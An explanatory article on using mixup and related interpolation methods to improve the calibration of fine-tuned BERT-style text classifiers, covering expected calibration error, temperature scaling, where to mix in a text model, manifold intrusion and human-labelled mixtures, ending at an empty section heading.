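# Mixup and manifold regularization for calibrated fine-tuning of pretrained language models

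## Confidence, calibration and the mixup rule

Mixup and manifold regularization are ways of training a neural network on artificial examples as well as real ones. Mixup makes an artificial example by averaging two real examples and their labels in the same proportion. Manifold regularization moves a real example either a short way toward another example or further, into a region with no real data, and trains the network to give smoother or less certain answers there. Mixup was introduced in 2017 for image classifiers. Around 2020, researchers started applying both ideas to pretrained language models such as BERT and RoBERTa, whose confidence often seemed higher than their accuracy justified after they were trained for a specific task.

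Calibration is the agreement between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. When a calibrated classifier is 80% confident, it is right 80% of the time. This matters wherever someone acts on its confidence, for instance by sending doubtful medical cases to a doctor and leaving the rest to the classifier. Most of the direct evidence on mixup and calibration in text comes from BERT and RoBERTa classifiers of 2020 to 2023, which are small by the standards of 2026.

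### From a text to a confidence

BERT (Google, 2018) and RoBERTa (Facebook, 2019) are encoders, networks that take in a text and return a vector (a long list of numbers) for each word or piece of a word. Google and Facebook pretrained them on large amounts of unlabelled text by hiding some of the words and having the network predict them. To turn an encoder into a classifier, a practitioner adds a small layer that computes one raw score per class from a vector representing the whole text. Fine-tuning then adjusts the new layer, and usually all of the encoder's roughly 110 million weights, on labelled examples. Each pass through the training set is called an epoch.

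The raw scores are called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …]

where zₖ is the logit of class k. The class with the largest probability is the prediction, and that probability is the confidence. Suppose a film-review classifier gives some review a logit of 4 for "positive" and 1 for "negative". Then exp(4) is 54.6 and exp(1) is 2.7, so the confidence is 54.6 / 57.3, or 0.95.

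Fine-tuning normally minimizes cross-entropy, which for one example is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. If the review is positive, a gap of 3 between the logits gives a loss of about 0.049. Widening the gap to 6 doesn't change the prediction, which was already right, but it raises the confidence to 0.998 and lowers the loss to 0.0025. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) pointed to this in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, when they found that large image classifiers were overconfident. Once a network gets nearly every training example right, it can still lower its loss by raising its confidence, and a bigger network has more room to do so.

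Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so the true probabilities minimize its average over unlimited fresh data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) attributes the fact that BERT-family models are moderately well calibrated to begin with to this property, but notes that it guarantees nothing about a network after training. Fine-tuning has limited data and often reuses the same few thousand labels many times.

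### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts test predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. Here is an invented case with 100 predictions in three bins.

| Predictions | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
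|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 14 | 70% | 10 points |
| 30 | 80% | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 50 | 96% | 45 | 90% | 6 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8%.

Merging the first two bins lowers the ECE without changing the classifier. The merged bin has 50 predictions, an average confidence of 72% and an accuracy of 70%, because the first bin was underconfident, the second overconfident, and the errors mostly cancel. The ECE falls to 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 4%. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that binned estimates of calibration error are biased, and that more data does not reliably remove the bias. Papers also bin predictions differently, so a half-point difference in ECE between two papers may mean nothing. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins, Desai and Durrett (2020) used ten in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, and Chen, Yuan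 and colleagues (2022) used a hundred in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, each holding the same number of predictions.

A low ECE does not make a classifier useful, so ECE is only meaningful alongside accuracy. Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020) note in *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* that a random guesser can reach zero calibration error. With two equally common classes, a coin flip that always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated but does not help distinguish the classes. Berta and colleagues formalize this by splitting the expected loss into calibration error, which the best possible remapping of the probabilities would remove, and refinement error, which would remain. All of the coin flip's expected loss is refinement error.

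*The Reliability Paradox* (2024) questions whether language models with low calibration error also use sound decision rules, since fine-tuned models tend to pick up shortcuts, such as relying on keywords that happen to accompany a label in the training data.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the simplest fix for overconfidence and doesn't change the trained network. It divides every logit by one positive number T before the softmax. With logits of 4 and 1, T = 1 changes nothing and the confidence is 0.95. At T = 2 the logits become 2 and 0.5, and the confidence falls to 0.82. Larger values of T move the probabilities toward an even split, and values below 1 sharpen them. Accuracy stays the same because the order of the logits, and therefore the predicted class, never changes.

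Practitioners fit T after training by choosing the value that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out examples. Overfitting is unlikely because T is a single number. Guo and colleagues used this method to reduce the ECE of a 110-layer image network from 16.5% to 1.3%.

The held-out examples normally come from the same source as the training data, but the best T for one source can be far from the best T for another. Desai and Durrett fine-tuned BERT on SWAG, a task in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a sentence. The best T on SWAG was 0.99, so the model needed almost no correction. On HellaSWAG, a version of the task designed to be harder for pretrained models, the best T was 3.61, which no one could have worked out from SWAG data alone.

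### The mixup rule

Mixup intervenes earlier, during training. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, take two training examples at random, with inputs x₁ and x₂ and labels y₁ and y₂, and train the network on

x′ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

y′ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

Each label is a one-hot vector, with a 1 for the true class and 0s for the others. The mixing weight λ, between 0 and 1, is the first example's share of the mixture.

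Suppose there are three classes, and x₁ = (0.2, 0.8) belongs to the first and x₂ = (0.6, −0.4) to the second. With λ = 0.7, the mixed input is (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6, 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.4) = (0.32, 0.44), and the mixed label is (0.7, 0.3, 0). Cross-entropy against this label is lowest, at 0.61, when the network gives 70% to the first class and 30% to the second. If it gives 95% and 5%, the loss rises to 0.93. With the one-hot label of a correctly classified example, higher confidence would have lowered the loss instead.

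Zhang and colleagues draw a new λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which is symmetric around 0.5. The parameter α controls how much mixing occurs. As α approaches 0, nearly every λ is close to 0 or 1, so most mixtures are almost identical to one of the original examples and the method reduces to ordinary training. At α = 1, all values of λ between 0 and 1 are equally likely, and at large α they cluster around 0.5. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs, Zhang and colleagues improved accuracy with α between 0.1 and 0.4 and found that large values made the network underfit.

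Calibration seems to be more sensitive than accuracy to the mixup strength α. In *On Mixup Training*, the first study of mixup and calibration, Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) trained an image network on CIFAR-10. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 2.3% without mixup, 1.9% with α = 0.4, and 10% with α = 1, although the two mixup networks were about equally accurate. The network trained with α = 1 was underconfident.

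Label smoothing also softens labels, but it does so without a second example, by moving a little of the target probability from the true class to all the others. With a smoothing value of 0.1, the label (1, 0, 0) becomes (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). Every example of a class gets the same softened label, whereas a mixup label depends on the sampled partner and λ. The mixup rule also requires inputs that can be averaged. Words can't be averaged the way pixels can, so a text model has to mix some kind of vector.

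### Are fine-tuned encoders overconfident?

To motivate regularization, Kong and colleagues compared two classifiers on the 20 Newsgroups collection, where the task is to assign messages to discussion groups by topic. They used 15 of the 20 groups, with 7,010 training texts. One classifier was BERT, and the other was a small convolutional network, which slides filters over short runs of words and had no language-model pretraining. BERT raised accuracy from 83.9% to 87.4% but also raised ECE from 4.0% to 9.5%. If the error ran toward overconfidence in every bin, BERT's average confidence was about 97%, almost ten points above its accuracy. BERT's ECE in their main results, averaged over five random starts, was 9.2%, so the high ECE was not limited to a single run.

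Desai and Durrett had reported quite different results earlier in the same year. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another), Quora question pairs (judging whether two questions mean the same thing) and SWAG. On test data from the same source as the training data, ECE ranged from 1.8% to 2.7%. Two older networks without this pretraining had somewhat lower ECE on SNLI (1.0% and 1.3%) but higher ECE on the other two tasks.

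Kong and colleagues blamed BERT's size, arguing that a huge network easily overfits when it has little labelled data. Size alone cannot be the explanation, since Desai and Durrett used a BERT of the same size. But they fine-tuned it differently, using between 73,547 and 549,368 training examples and stopping after at most three epochs, or earlier if results on held-out data stopped improving. Kong and colleagues went through their 7,010 texts up to ten times, at a higher learning rate.

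Chen and colleagues give the best account of why that would matter. They fine-tuned RoBERTa and T5, an encoder-decoder model, varying one factor at a time, including the number of training steps and the number of examples. Early in training, accuracy and confidence rise at different speeds, and ECE goes up and down depending on which is ahead. Later, accuracy levels off while confidence keeps rising, even in wrong answers, and ECE grows. Two studies that stop training at different points can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Chen and colleagues warn that earlier conclusions may depend on the training setup.

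How thoroughly the model has fitted its training set seems to be what matters, and the number of weight updates is a poor guide to that. Three epochs of SNLI at Desai and Durrett's batch size take roughly 103,000 updates, while ten epochs of the newsgroup data take about 2,200. Yet the SNLI model was trained on each example at most three times.

In *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers*, Kim, Na and colleagues (2023) add three cases by training RoBERTa for ten epochs on all 20 newsgroups, on SST-2 (sentiment in film reviews) and on TREC (sorting questions by type). The table shows their results alongside the BERT results from the two earlier papers.

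| Data | Source | Training examples | Epochs | Error rate | ECE | ECE ÷ error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Desai and Durrett | 549,368 | up to 3 | 10.0% | 2.5% | 0.26 |
| Quora pairs | Desai and Durrett | 363,871 | up to 3 | 9.7% | 2.7% | 0.28 |
| SWAG | Desai and Durrett | 73,547 | up to 3 | 20.6% | 2.5% | 0.12 |
| 15 newsgroups | Kong and colleagues | 7,010 | up to 10 | 12.6% | 9.2% | 0.73 |
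| 20 newsgroups | Kim and colleagues | about 9,100 | 10 | 14.0% | 9.5% | 0.68 |
| SST-2 | Kim and colleagues | about 7,000 | 10 | 5.7% | 4.1% | 0.73 |
| TREC | Kim and colleagues | about 4,900 | 10 | 2.6% | 2.4% | 0.93 |

The last column compares ECE with error rate because ECE alone is misleading on TREC. Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so a model that is overconfident across the board cannot have an ECE above its error rate. RoBERTa's error rate on TREC was 2.6%, so its ECE of 2.4% was close to the maximum, even though it looks as good as any in Desai and Durrett. Relative to error rate, ECE clearly separates models trained briefly on large datasets from those trained for a long time on small ones.

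The pattern fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the tasks differ as well as the training. 20 Newsgroups may be hard to calibrate on, because Guo and colleagues found an ECE of 8.0% there for a small network with no language-model pretraining. The amount of training data has no simple effect on ECE. When Kim and colleagues cut their training sets to a tenth, ECE rose to 4.1% on TREC, 7.4% on SST-2 and 11.4% on 20 Newsgroups, but the models also made more mistakes. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) tested a fine-tuned encoder at several training-set sizes and found ECE between 4.1% and 9.6%, with no steady decline as data grew. The encoder was overconfident by 4.8 points with 5% of the rows and by 6.6 points with all of them.

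The evidence on training length has held up better. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied eight models on image classification and multiple-choice questions. Later training improved accuracy only slightly and left the models considerably worse calibrated than their early versions.

### What confidence should be on unfamiliar text

Later papers cite Desai and Durrett for opposite conclusions. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites them as finding that fine-tuned encoders are well calibrated, while *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (2026) lists them among those who showed that BERT-style models are poorly calibrated. Their results give some support for both conclusions, since the same models had an ECE of 1.8% to 2.7% on data from the source they were trained on and 3.6% to 12.6% on data from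 a new source.

A new source is only one way for test data to be unfamiliar, and papers label the different ways inconsistently. Desai and Durrett use "out-of-domain" for data from the same task but a different source, and *On the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models using Mixup* (Park and Caragea, 2022) does the same. Kong and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" for texts that belong to none of the training classes. Chen and colleagues apply that term to HANS and ANLI, two inference datasets that researchers designed to make models fail. On ANLI, a fine-tuned T5 averaged 86% confidence at 31% accuracy. These conditions need to be separated because the right level of confidence is different in each.

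Under domain shift, the data come from a different source but the classes are the same. Each example still has a correct answer, so a calibrated model's confidence should still equal its accuracy on the new data. BERT's accuracy fell from 90.0% on SNLI to 73.5% on MNLI, a similar dataset that covers more kinds of writing. If BERT had been calibrated on both datasets, its average confidence would also have fallen by 16.5 points.

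A classifier is always wrong on data from unseen classes, as when a newsgroup classifier receives a film review. Kong and colleagues consider the ideal prediction to be an even spread of probability over the K training classes, which gives a confidence of 1/K, or 6.7% with 15 classes. ECE is unsuitable for this case because accuracy is always zero and confidence cannot fall below 1/K. Researchers instead check whether a confidence threshold separates unseen-class texts from texts in the training classes.

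Perturbed inputs are test texts that someone has altered with typos, rewording or a deliberate attack, while the correct label stays the same. A review with two misspelled words is still plainly positive or negative, so a model that continues to classify such reviews correctly should stay confident rather than spread its probability evenly across the classes. Confidence should drop only as much as accuracy does. A method that lowers confidence on everything unusual will look good on unseen classes but may make the model underconfident on misspelled text. In the first study of mixup and calibration, Thulasidasan and colleagues tested unseen classes and random noise but left adversarially perturbed inputs to later work.

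## Choosing what to interpolate in a text model

The mixup rule works directly on photographs because a network receives each one as a grid of brightness values. Averaging two grids of the same size gives another image, which looks like a double exposure. In an even mixture of a cat photograph and a dog photograph, a person can often make out both animals.

Averaging two sentences doesn't produce a sentence, so researchers applying mixup to text have tried mixing the word vectors that enter the network, the vectors partway through it, the single vector at its end, and pieces of the text itself.

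### Why sentences don't average

BERT splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 entries. The numbers are only labels. If "good" were entry 2,000 and "bad" entry 4,000, their average would be entry 3,000, which might be "river". In *MixText*, Chen, Yang and Yang (2020) call interpolating discrete tokens infeasible for this reason. The network first looks up a vector for each token, called its word embedding, and these vectors can be averaged. But only about 30,000 points in the embedding space belong to tokens, and the midpoint between two of them almost never matches another token.

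Sentences also differ in length. Researchers can crop or rescale photographs to a common size, but cutting a sentence short may remove the words that determine its label. They usually lengthen the shorter text with filler tokens, called padding, which mixup then blends into real words. In *MixUp Training Leads to Reduced Overfitting and Improved Calibration*, Zhang and Vaidya (2021) fine-tuned BERT on 64 film-review sentences and mixed the word embeddings. Accuracy was between 80% and 82%, depending on the filler token, when they padded each pair only to the length of its longer sentence, but fell to between 68% and 74% when they padded every sentence to the length of the longest one in the data.

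Even in sentences of equal length, words at the same position needn't be related. The third word may be a verb in one sentence and a noun in the other, and their average has no clear grammatical role. Pixels at the same position in two images needn't be related either, but averaging the images preserves the outlines of both objects, whereas much of a sentence's meaning depends on order and grammar. Zhang and Vaidya therefore expected embedding mixing to do badly on CoLA, where the task is to judge whether sentences are grammatical. The score, a correlation on which 100 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 52.5 without mixup to 50.8 with mixed embeddings, but with standard errors of 0.6 and 0.8, that drop is suggestive at best.

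A single word can also reverse a label, as "not" does when "the film is good" becomes "the film is not good". Guo, Mao and Zhang (2019) point out in *Augmenting Data with Mixup for Sentence Classification* that text has no simple counterpart to rotating or flipping a photograph, because a slight change of wording can change the meaning completely. Averaging word vectors makes the effect of such a word unpredictable. If the vector at one position is 30% "not" and 70% an unrelated word, the negation won't necessarily have 30% of its usual effect on the network's output.

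The problem is worse when the label describes a relation between two texts. Suppose "a dog is running" is paired with "an animal is moving", which follows from it, and "a woman is asleep" is paired with "a woman is singing", which contradicts it. An even mixture of the two pairs has the label "half follows, half contradicts". But the mixture also combines "a dog is running" with "a woman is singing", and neither half of the label describes how those two are related. BERT also receives each pair as one sequence with a separator token between the texts. The separators of two pairs usually fall at different positions, so mixing blends a separator with a word. Yoon, Kim and Park (2021) suggest in *SSMix* that the network may then fail to identify where one text ends and the other begins.

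### Mixing word embeddings

Guo, Mao and Zhang mixed text at the shallowest point where averaging is possible. They padded all sentences to the same length and averaged the embeddings position by position:

e′ₜ = λaₜ + (1 − λ)bₜ

where aₜ and bₜ are the embeddings of the two texts' tokens at position t. The labels mix in the same proportion, and every layer of the network processes the mixture.

For example, suppose mixup combines "great film", a positive review, with "the plot was dull", a negative one, with λ = 0.6. BERT puts a start marker before each text and a separator after it. If extra separators pad the shorter text, which worked best for Zhang and Vaidya, the network receives the following six vectors.

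| Position | "Great film" | "The plot was dull" | What the network receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start marker | start marker | start marker |
| 2 | great | the | 0.6 × great + 0.4 × the |
| 3 | film | plot | 0.6 × film + 0.4 × plot |
| 4 | separator | was | 0.6 × separator + 0.4 × was |
| 5 | padding (separator) | dull | 0.6 × separator + 0.4 × dull |
| 6 | padding (separator) | separator | separator |

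The mixed label is 60% positive and 40% negative. Four of the six vectors are not the embedding of any token. "Film" and "plot" happen to occupy the same position and probably average to something sensible, but "dull", the only word that makes the second review negative, is blended with padding.

Mixing word embeddings seems to do surprisingly little harm. Guo, Mao and Zhang trained two kinds of small network from scratch on five sentence-classification tasks, and embedding mixing improved the average accuracy of both on all five. On one set of film reviews, it raised a convolutional network's accuracy from 75.5% to 78.0%, while mixing the final sentence vectors instead gave 77.9%. The exception came when they froze the word embeddings during training, where mixing lowered the accuracy of a convolutional network with random embeddings from 80.4% to 77.5% on the SST-2 film reviews. This suggests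 that the network needs to adjust its embeddings to the mixtures. They left open what the mixed sentences look like and why the method works.

### Mixing at a middle layer

The idea of mixing inside the network comes from image classification. Verma, Lamb and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Manifold Mixup*. Despite the name, their method is mixup applied to hidden vectors, and it doesn't involve pushing examples toward or away from the data. For each batch of training examples it works as follows:

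1. Pick a layer at random from a list of eligible layers.
2. Run two sets of examples through the network up to that layer.
3. Average their hidden vectors, and their labels, with the same λ.
4. Run the mixture through the remaining layers.
5. Compute the loss and update all the weights, including those below the chosen layer.

If the list contains only the input, the method is ordinary mixup. Verma and colleagues reasoned that deeper layers represent more abstract features, so averaging hidden vectors is more likely to produce something meaningful than averaging pixels. On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer network had an error rate of 4.83% without mixup, 3.82% with ordinary mixup and 2.95% with hidden-state mixup.

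Chen, Yang and Yang adapted the method to BERT under the name TMix. It forms one part of MixText, which learns from a few labelled texts and many unlabelled ones. At layer m, TMix computes

h′ₘ = λaₘ + (1 − λ)bₘ

where aₘ and bₘ are the two texts' hidden vectors, and the remaining layers process h′ₘ as they would any other hidden vectors. For every batch, TMix draws m from layers 7, 9 and 12. It also replaces λ with 1 − λ whenever that is larger, so the same text always dominates the mixture.

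By the seventh layer, the vector at each position contains information from the rest of the sentence, because every layer of BERT combines information across positions. Mixing the two reviews there would blend vectors that each carry some information about a whole review, rather than just the word "dull" and a separator. The texts still need padding, though, and their positions still don't correspond.

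Chen, Yang and Yang chose the layers based on earlier research into what each layer of BERT represents, then tested other choices on AG News, a dataset of news stories in four topics, using only ten labelled stories per topic. Without mixup, accuracy was 69.5%. The table ranks the layer choices from best to worst.

| Layers available for mixing | Accuracy | Change from no mixup |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 9 and 12 | 74.1% | +4.6 points |
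| 6, 7, 9 and 12 | 72.2% | +2.7 points |
| 6, 7 and 9 | 71.9% | +2.4 points |
| 3, 4, 6, 7, 9 and 12 | 71.6% | +2.1 points |
| 3 and 4 | 70.4% | +0.9 points |
| 0, 1 and 2 | 69.3% | −0.2 points |

Layer 0 is the embedding layer. Mixing at deeper layers generally worked better, but adding layer 6 to the best set lowered accuracy by 1.9 points. Chen, Yang and Yang explain that layer 6 mostly represents the depth of a sentence's grammatical structure, which is of little use for sorting news. With 40 training texts, chance could explain the drop equally well. The benefit of TMix also depends on having little labelled data. With 2,500 labelled stories per topic, it raised accuracy only from 90.8% to 91.0%.

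MixText uses a twelve-layer version of BERT, so a mixture made at layer 12 passes through no more encoder layers. MixText then averages the vectors at all positions into one sentence vector. Mixing is also an averaging step, and the order of the two steps doesn't change the result, so mixing at layer 12 is essentially the same as mixing the final sentence vectors. Layer 12, one of the three layers in the best set, is therefore not really an intermediate layer.

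### Mixing the final sentence vector

Final-vector mixing runs each text through the whole encoder separately and mixes only the results:

h′ = λh₁ + (1 − λ)h₂

where h₁ and h₂ are the vectors that the encoder computes for the two texts. The classification layer then turns h′ into logits. Most of the obstacles disappear. Every text yields one vector of 768 numbers, whatever its length, so there is no padding to blend and no positions to match. The encoder also deals with "not", with grammar and with the relation between paired texts before any mixing takes place.

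Guo, Mao and Zhang tried this on small networks, and two groups later applied it to BERT. Sun, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Mixup-Transformer*, fixed λ at 0.5 and mixed only in the second half of training, so that the encoder could first learn good vectors for the task. Zhang and Vaidya drew a new λ for every batch and mixed throughout training. *MixPro* (2023) applies the same operation to prompt-based classifiers, in which the model fills in a blank such as "the review was ___". It mixes the vectors at the blank.

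The results on sentence pairs are mixed. Sun and colleagues tested two sizes of BERT on eight tasks and reported better scores with mixup in 14 of 16 comparisons. The largest gain in accuracy was on RTE, where the model judges whether one text follows from another. The smaller BERT rose from 68.2% to 71.8%, but the RTE development set has fewer than 280 pairs, so this amounts to ten more correct answers. The larger BERT got only one more right. Zhang and Vaidya found no gain on RTE, with 63.8% both with and without mixup, and note that Sun and colleagues used a different training schedule. Final-vector mixing does not seem to reduce accuracy on pairs, but it is less clear that it helps.

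A drawback of mixing the encoder's outputs is that the encoder never processes a mixture. Suppose the encoder turns "great film" into (2, 0) and "the plot was dull" into (−1, 1), using two numbers instead of 768, and the classification layer computes the gap between the positive and negative logits as twice the first number minus the second. With λ = 0.6, the mixture is (0.8, 0.4). The gap is 4 for "great film", −3 for "the plot was dull" and 1.2 for the mixture.

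That 1.2 is also 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (−3). The match is no accident, because the classification layer in BERT is linear. With a weight matrix W and a constant vector b,

Wh′ + b = λ(Wh₁ + b) + (1 − λ)(Wh₂ + b)

Mixing final vectors constrains only how the last layer responds to points between two real texts. That layer is linear, so the logits of the two texts already determine the logits of every mixture between them. When the embeddings are mixed instead, the mixture passes through twelve nonlinear layers before the logits are computed. The network could respond to it in many ways, and training pushes that response toward the mixed label.

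Final-vector mixing still changes the encoder, because the loss on a mixture depends on both texts' vectors. If p stands for the predicted probabilities and y′ for the mixed label, the gradients of the cross-entropy are

∂L/∂h₁ = λWᵀ(p − y′)

∂L/∂h₂ = (1 − λ)Wᵀ(p − y′)

Both gradients point the same way and differ only in size. In the example, a gap of 1.2 gives the mixture a 77% probability of being positive, while its label is 60%, so a training step moves both vectors to lower the gap. "Great film" drops slightly below 4, becoming less confidently positive, and "The plot was dull" drops slightly below −3, becoming more confidently negative. The gradients continue down into the encoder and adjust its weights.

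An experiment by Verma and colleagues suggests that these deeper adjustments matter. They repeated hidden-state mixup on CIFAR-10 but blocked gradients from reaching the layers below the mixing point. The error rate was 4.33%, compared with 2.95% when gradients could pass and 4.83% without mixup, so blocking the gradients removed almost three quarters of the benefit. The experiment used images and mixed at a randomly chosen layer, so the proportion may be quite different for BERT's final vector.

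### Swapping spans of text

Instead of averaging two texts, Yoon, Kim and Park's SSMix replaces the least salient run of tokens in one text with the most salient run of the same length from another. A token's saliency is how strongly the loss changes when its embedding changes slightly. Other researchers use saliency to choose which examples to pair. In SSMix, the donor text's share of the label is the fraction of tokens in the mixed text that came from the donor.

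For example, the receiving text might be "we saw it on a Sunday and it was dull", and the donor "a truly wonderful film". If "a Sunday" is the least salient pair of words and "truly wonderful" the most salient, the result is "we saw it on truly wonderful and it was dull". Two of its ten words come from the positive review, so the label is 20% positive and 80% negative.

Every token in the mixture is real, with no padding blended in. For tasks with two texts, SSMix swaps between the two first texts and between the two second texts, and leaves the separator in place. It doesn't preserve grammar or allow a freely chosen λ, and computing saliency roughly doubles the training time compared with other mixup methods. Its labels are also questionable. In the example, two of the three words that express an opinion are positive, yet the label is only 20% positive. SSMix keeps the donor's most salient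 words and discards the receiver's least salient ones, so the donor's effect on the meaning probably tends to exceed its share of the tokens. TreeMix, which *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (2024) describes, takes more account of grammar by breaking sentences into phrases and recombining them.

Yoon, Kim and Park compared SSMix with embedding mixing and TMix on BERT. The table gives average accuracy over five runs on two single-text tasks (SST-2 and a version of TREC with 47 question types) and two text-pair tasks (MNLI and RTE).

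| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | RTE | TREC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixup | 92.96% | 84.27% | 65.56% | 86.68% |
| Embedding mixing | 93.03% | 84.35% | 67.73% | 90.04% |
| TMix | 93.03% | 84.33% | 66.86% | 90.16% |
| SSMix | 93.10% | 84.54% | 67.22% | 90.24% |

The three mixup methods are within about 0.2 points of one another everywhere except on RTE, where a difference of 0.87 points amounts to two or three sentence pairs. The comparison with no mixup favors mixup, because each mixup run started from the best version of the model trained without mixup, continued for five more epochs, and kept the better of the two scores. A mixup method therefore could not score below the first row, and some of the large gain on TREC may be due to the extra training.

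Where the mixing happens seems to matter little for accuracy once there is a reasonable amount of data. Calibration may be more sensitive to the choice, since Zhang and Vaidya got lower ECE from mixing at random layers than from mixing embeddings.

### Manifold intrusion

All of these methods assume that a mixed input should have a mixed label. Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018) showed how this assumption can fail in their paper *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*. When they averaged a handwritten "1" and a handwritten "5", some of the results looked like an "8". Mixup labels such an image half "1" and half "5", although nearly identical images in the training set are labeled "8". They call this problem manifold intrusion. It occurs when a mixture of two examples lands on the data manifold, the region where real examples lie, and its label conflicts with that of a real example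 there.

They argue that this does damage because mixed examples can conflict with real ones. If every real example has exactly one correct class, and a mixture of two classes lands on a real example, the original data require the network to assign that point a single class with certainty, while mixup requires it to split the probability between two classes. No function can do both, so the network has to compromise and fits the real data less well. This could explain why large values of α, which produce more mixtures near the midpoint, sometimes make a network underfit.

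Suppose a classifier sorts reviews into one to five stars, and its encoder places them along a line in order of rating. The midpoint between a one-star review and a five-star review is then where the three-star reviews are. Mixup labels that midpoint half one-star and half five-star, with no probability on three stars.

Hidden-state mixup can avoid this conflict because the encoder can learn to put the three-star reviews somewhere else. Verma and colleagues proved that a sufficiently flexible network can fit all the mixed labels at once if the number of dimensions in the hidden layer is at least the number of classes minus one. Five star ratings need only four dimensions, and BERT's final vector has 768. In the solution they describe, examples of the same class don't vary in the directions that separate the classes, so mixtures with different labels never fall on the same point. Their results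 on handwritten digits showed a shift toward this solution. A measure of within-class variation that excludes the direction of greatest variation was 78.7 without mixup, 66.9 with ordinary mixup and 41.0 with hidden-state mixup.

The proof shows that such an arrangement exists, but a few epochs of fine-tuning may not find it. *Mixup Regularization* (2025) warns that intrusion can also occur in hidden layers, because the manifold a network learns may have the wrong shape. As a remedy, it describes local mixup, which favours pairs of nearby examples.

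Until recently, nobody could check for intrusion in text directly, because a mixed vector isn't readable. In *inversedMixup*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small adaptor to translate a classifier's sentence vectors into inputs for a large language model, until the language model could reconstruct a sentence from its vector alone. They then passed mixed vectors through the adaptor. From a mixture of a question about a place and a question about a number, the language model produced a sentence with content from both.

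The reconstructed sentences often didn't fit their mixed labels. Kong, Zhang and colleagues distinguish mismatched sentences that belong entirely to one of the two original classes from those that belong to an unrelated class. They describe this mismatch, called intrusion, as prevalent in text mixup. To fix it, they have the language model relabel each reconstructed sentence before it goes into the training set.

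This is the most direct evidence so far, but it depends on the translation from vector to text. A language model tends to produce a normal sentence from any input, so a reconstruction that clearly belongs to one class doesn't prove that the mixed vector was close to real examples of that class. *LINDA* (2021) trained a model to write sentences partway between two others. In one example, both inputs were badly formed, and the model produced a tidy, Wikipedia-style sentence that overlapped only vaguely with either.

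### How people judge mixed images

Another way to test mixed labels is to ask people. Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) did this in *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, with 159 participants and mixed pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The study covered only images, and its participants could look at the mixtures, which is not possible with mixed word embeddings.

In one experiment, 70 people chose which of eleven mixtures of two pictures looked most like an even blend. On average they chose the true midpoint, but their choices varied widely. For 101 of the 249 pairs, at least one version of the task produced a choice 15 points or more away from the midpoint.

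In another experiment, 81 people saw a mixed picture, were told its two classes, and estimated the proportions. The typical estimates followed an S-shaped curve instead of the straight line that mixup assumes, so people saw a picture with a dominant class as purer than it was. Estimates for individual pictures could be much further off. The average estimate for one even mixture of a bird and a cat was 99% bird. Eight other participants could spread their probability over all ten classes, and they sometimes put part of it on a class that was in neither of the original pictures, which is what manifold intrusion would look like to a person.

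Collins and colleagues then tested whether better labels improve classifiers. They trained networks on 7,000 ordinary pictures plus 2,070 mixed ones and varied only the labels of the mixed pictures.

| Labels on the mixed pictures | Calibration error | Cross-entropy against people's labels |
|---|---|---|
| No mixed pictures | 0.28 | 2.02 |
| Random | 0.24 | 2.11 |
| Standard mixup | 0.23 | 1.65 |
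| People's estimates | 0.24 | 1.78 |
| People's estimates, softened where they were unsure | 0.19 | 1.48 |

Lower is better in both columns. People's estimates did slightly worse than the standard labels, even though they matched what people saw. Random labels improved calibration almost as much as the standard labels did, but they made the cross-entropy worse. Getting the proportions right seems to have helped calibration only a little here, while expressing more uncertainty on the mixtures that people found hard helped more. In a larger test, where every training picture was a mixture, Collins and colleagues replaced the straight line with curves fitted to people's estimates, and calibration error stayed at 0.10.

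If the same holds for text, wrong labels from manifold intrusion may matter less for calibration than for accuracy. But the experiment used low-resolution images and few mixtures, and Collins and colleagues caution that human judgments may match mixup's labels more or less closely on other kinds of data.

### Definitions in current use

Recent papers still use the definitions from 2019 to 2021. The 2024 survey sorts text mixup by whether it works on whole samples, tokens or hidden vectors. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) use mixing to hide private text from a server in *The Art of Mixology*, and they divide earlier methods in two. In token-level mixup, each token comes from one of the two texts, as in SSMix. In representation-level mixup, the method averages vectors, and the typical form they give is final-vector mixing with the loss

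λL(h′, y₁) + (1 − λ)L(h′, y₂)

With cross-entropy, this is identical to training on a mixed label, because cross-entropy adds up one term per class, weighted by the label.

Chen, Gao and colleagues also observe that text mixup is still largely limited to classification, and that token-by-token mixing for text generation is much less explored. The term "mixup" is now also used more loosely. In *LM-mixup* (2025), a language model merges existing texts into a new one without averaging any vectors or labels.

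## How mixing examples changes a model's confidence

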